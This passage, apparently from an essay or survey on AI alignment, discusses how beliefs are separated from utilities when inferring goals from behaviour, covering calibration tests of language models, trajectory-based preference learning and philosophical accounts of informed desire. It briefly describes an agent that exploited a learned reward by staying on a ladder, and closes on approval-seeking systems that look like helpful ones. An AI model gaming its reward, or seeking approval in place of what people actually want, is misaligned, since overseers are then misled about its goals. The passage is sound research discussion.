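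- Among patients with the same stated probability, the model's decisions should give no further information about who is ill. If it treats the ill ones more often, it knows more than it has said.
- As the stated probability rises, the model's decisions should shift towards actions that are better suited to patients who have the disease.

In four medical settings, the models' decisions revealed information that their stated probabilities left out, though the gap was small for the strongest models.

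A developer could use such checks to choose the right remedy. Yamin and colleagues point out that a medical system may fail to ask a patient follow-up questions because it is overconfident about the diagnosis or because it gives weight to not burdening the patient. If its stated probabilities pass both checks, but diagnoses it gives a 95 per cent probability are right only 70 per cent of the time, overconfidence is the more likely explanation.

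The checks require that the system's utility depend only on its action and the patient's true condition, not on what it observes about the patient. Without this restriction, a system that gets utility from treating people who cough would be indistinguishable from one that believes coughing is a sign of the disease. Yamin and colleagues count both as having a belief, so the line between belief and utility in such cases is partly a convention.

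Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test whether a single number per case, read as a degree of belief, can predict a language model's answers to many different questions. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. Some answers were probabilities and others were decisions, including bets at stated odds. For the most capable models, the number inferred from one type of answer ranked the other answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons. Less capable models were much less predictable.

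This is good evidence that the strongest models act on something like a stable belief, at least in these tasks. But the decisions alone don't determine how strong that belief is. In Smolin and Wilder's main model, raising the log-odds of every belief by the same amount, and the thresholds for acting to match, leaves the predicted decisions unchanged. The stated probabilities fix the scale, so the observer has to trust that they are about right on average.

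*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates both a language model's preferences and flaws in its decision-making, such as random lapses, a tendency to repeat moves and looking only one step ahead. The method assumes that the rules of the game and the partner's behaviour are known. If the model had a false belief about its partner, the method could therefore misclassify it as an unusual preference or as bad planning.

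### Goals that contain beliefs

The robot that watched the machine's owner mistook the owner's false belief for a utility. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, look for a way to avoid such mistakes. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and compares two short paths. Path A takes one step and ends at the left edge of a grid, which is a dead end, while path B takes two steps and gets closer to the treasure. The person prefers A because they mistakenly believe the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left would reappear on the right, near the treasure.

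A learning system's inference from this choice depends on its model of how people compare paths. If the model is that people only add up the rewards along each path, A has the higher total whatever the person believes, because every step has the same small penalty. Someone who preferred B would then seem to like taking extra steps. If the model is that people judge each step by how good it really is, the system would infer that there must be something valuable at the left edge, because the grid it has been given doesn't wrap around.

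Marklund and Van Roy propose a third assumption, that the person adds the rewards along the path to their own estimate of what will follow. The system learns both the rewards and these estimates. In the example, it finds a high estimate for the left edge but no reward there, so the false belief does not become part of the utility.

This works because two paths that end in the same place have the same estimated future, so a choice between them depends only on the rewards along the way. Marklund and Van Roy prove that if a set of rewards and estimates reproduces all of a person's choices between finite paths, the rewards correctly express the person's long-run preferences. This holds even if the person's picture of the future is completely wrong, as long as, in that picture, where a path ends doesn't affect what happens in the very long run. Someone who imagines running the machine gently forever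 violates this condition, because in their picture a working machine keeps working and a broken one stays broken. Permanent damage is the difficult case here, as it is for the theorem about agents that pursue many goals.

Mixing up rewards and estimates has caused failures in practice. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward learned from people's judgements. The player has to climb a ladder to get a key. People approved of the agent's climbing because it led towards the key, but the learned reward scored the climb as good in itself, so the agent went to the top rung and stayed there.

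### Is a misjudged utility a kind of ignorance?

These methods all assume that beliefs and utilities are separate. But someone who misjudges their utility may just be ignorant of what they would want if they knew more.

The philosopher Peter Railton gave an influential version of this view in *Moral Realism* (1986). He argued that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want their actual self to pursue. In his example, a dehydrated traveller craves milk, although clear fluids would do him more good. If he knew everything about his condition, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids instead.

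On this view, an owner who values a gentle day at 0.4 may be as ignorant as one who underestimates the risk. Perhaps they have never tried gentle running and would value it at 0.8 if they knew what it was like. Telling them about breakdowns would not change their valuation, but a week of gentle running might. The result of testing an agent by telling it the facts therefore depends on whether those facts include what the agent's own life would be like.

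In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel objected that nobody could be fully informed in this sense. To compare two lives, a person would have to know what each is like from the inside, and for some lives this takes experience. No one can have all these experiences at once, and if a person has them one after another, the earlier ones affect how the later ones feel. If the person forgets each experience before the next, it is unclear how they could compare them. Some lives also depend on not knowing the alternatives. If the result depends on the order of the experiences, a person may have several fully informed utilities, with no single correct one from which to measure the utility error e.

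David Hume held the opposing view that a desire can be unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief about what exists or how to achieve something. On this view, an owner who knows everything, including what gentle days are like, and still values them at 0.4 has made no mistake. Their utility error is only a difference from somebody else's utility, as it is for Tětek and colleagues. Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result to Hume's argument that one can't infer what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

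The bounds on value loss hold on either view, because they require only some utility against which to measure the loss. The views differ on whether learning more could ever remove the error.

### Caring about things that may not exist

A wrong model can also make it unclear what an agent's utility is about. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth points out that people mostly care about things they infer, such as other people's happiness, rather than what they directly see or hear. These things are variables in a person's model of the world. People want others to actually be happy, not just seem happy, but some of the variables they care about may correspond to nothing real. Wentworth's example is someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts.

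Suppose a householder leaves food out every night for a ghost, and there are no ghosts. One could say that the food is wasted and the householder loses value through a false belief. One could also say that the householder really cares about honouring the dead, in which case the food serves its purpose and no value is lost. Both interpretations are consistent with there being no ghosts, so the value loss has no definite size until someone decides what the householder's utility refers to in the real world.

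Wentworth applies this to an AI system trying to help someone. The system may make bad predictions if it uses the person's model of the world, but a better model may not contain the things the person cares about. The person's behaviour is only a limited guide to what they value, because it depends on their estimates rather than on how things are. It also reveals nothing about how much they value things their choices can't affect, such as the happiness of people they will never meet.

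The problem is less severe for many ordinary things. Wentworth notes that trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and that an alien with a very different model would probably recognise it, because examining one tree helps predict others. People who adopt a more accurate model of trees therefore don't usually wonder what they had cared about.

### Meaning well and getting it wrong

Paul Christiano draws the line between the two failings elsewhere. In *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018), he calls an AI system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. The definition concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. If a system buys someone apples because it thinks they like them, but they prefer oranges, Christiano still counts it as aligned. He treats its misunderstanding as a failure of competence, like not knowing that the shop is closed.

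In the scheme of Tětek and colleagues, the same system could count as having a misjudged utility, because it assigns too much utility to apples. The two descriptions suit different questions. We can calculate the value loss from a fixed error if we know how wrong the system is about apples, but to predict whether it will accept correction, we need to know why it buys them. The robot that inferred the wrong utility from watching the machine's owner was, in Christiano's sense, trying to do what the owner wanted, and it would have readily accepted correction.

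In the discussion of the post, Rohin Shah contrasted Christiano's division with another common one, in which designers first define the right goal and then build something that optimises for it. In that division, misunderstanding what people want is a problem with defining the goal, not with competence. Christiano's definition doesn't equate being aligned with being safe, so it allows for the further objection that a well-meaning system can still cause a disaster if it misunderstands badly enough.

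It is harder to tell what a system is trying to do. Christiano acknowledges that "trying" and "what the person wants" need clarification, and the results on inferring goals from behaviour suggest that observing the system won't be enough. If someone tells the apple buyer that the person prefers oranges, a system that is trying to help will buy oranges, and one with a fixed preference for apples won't. But a system that is only trying to get the person's approval will also buy oranges.
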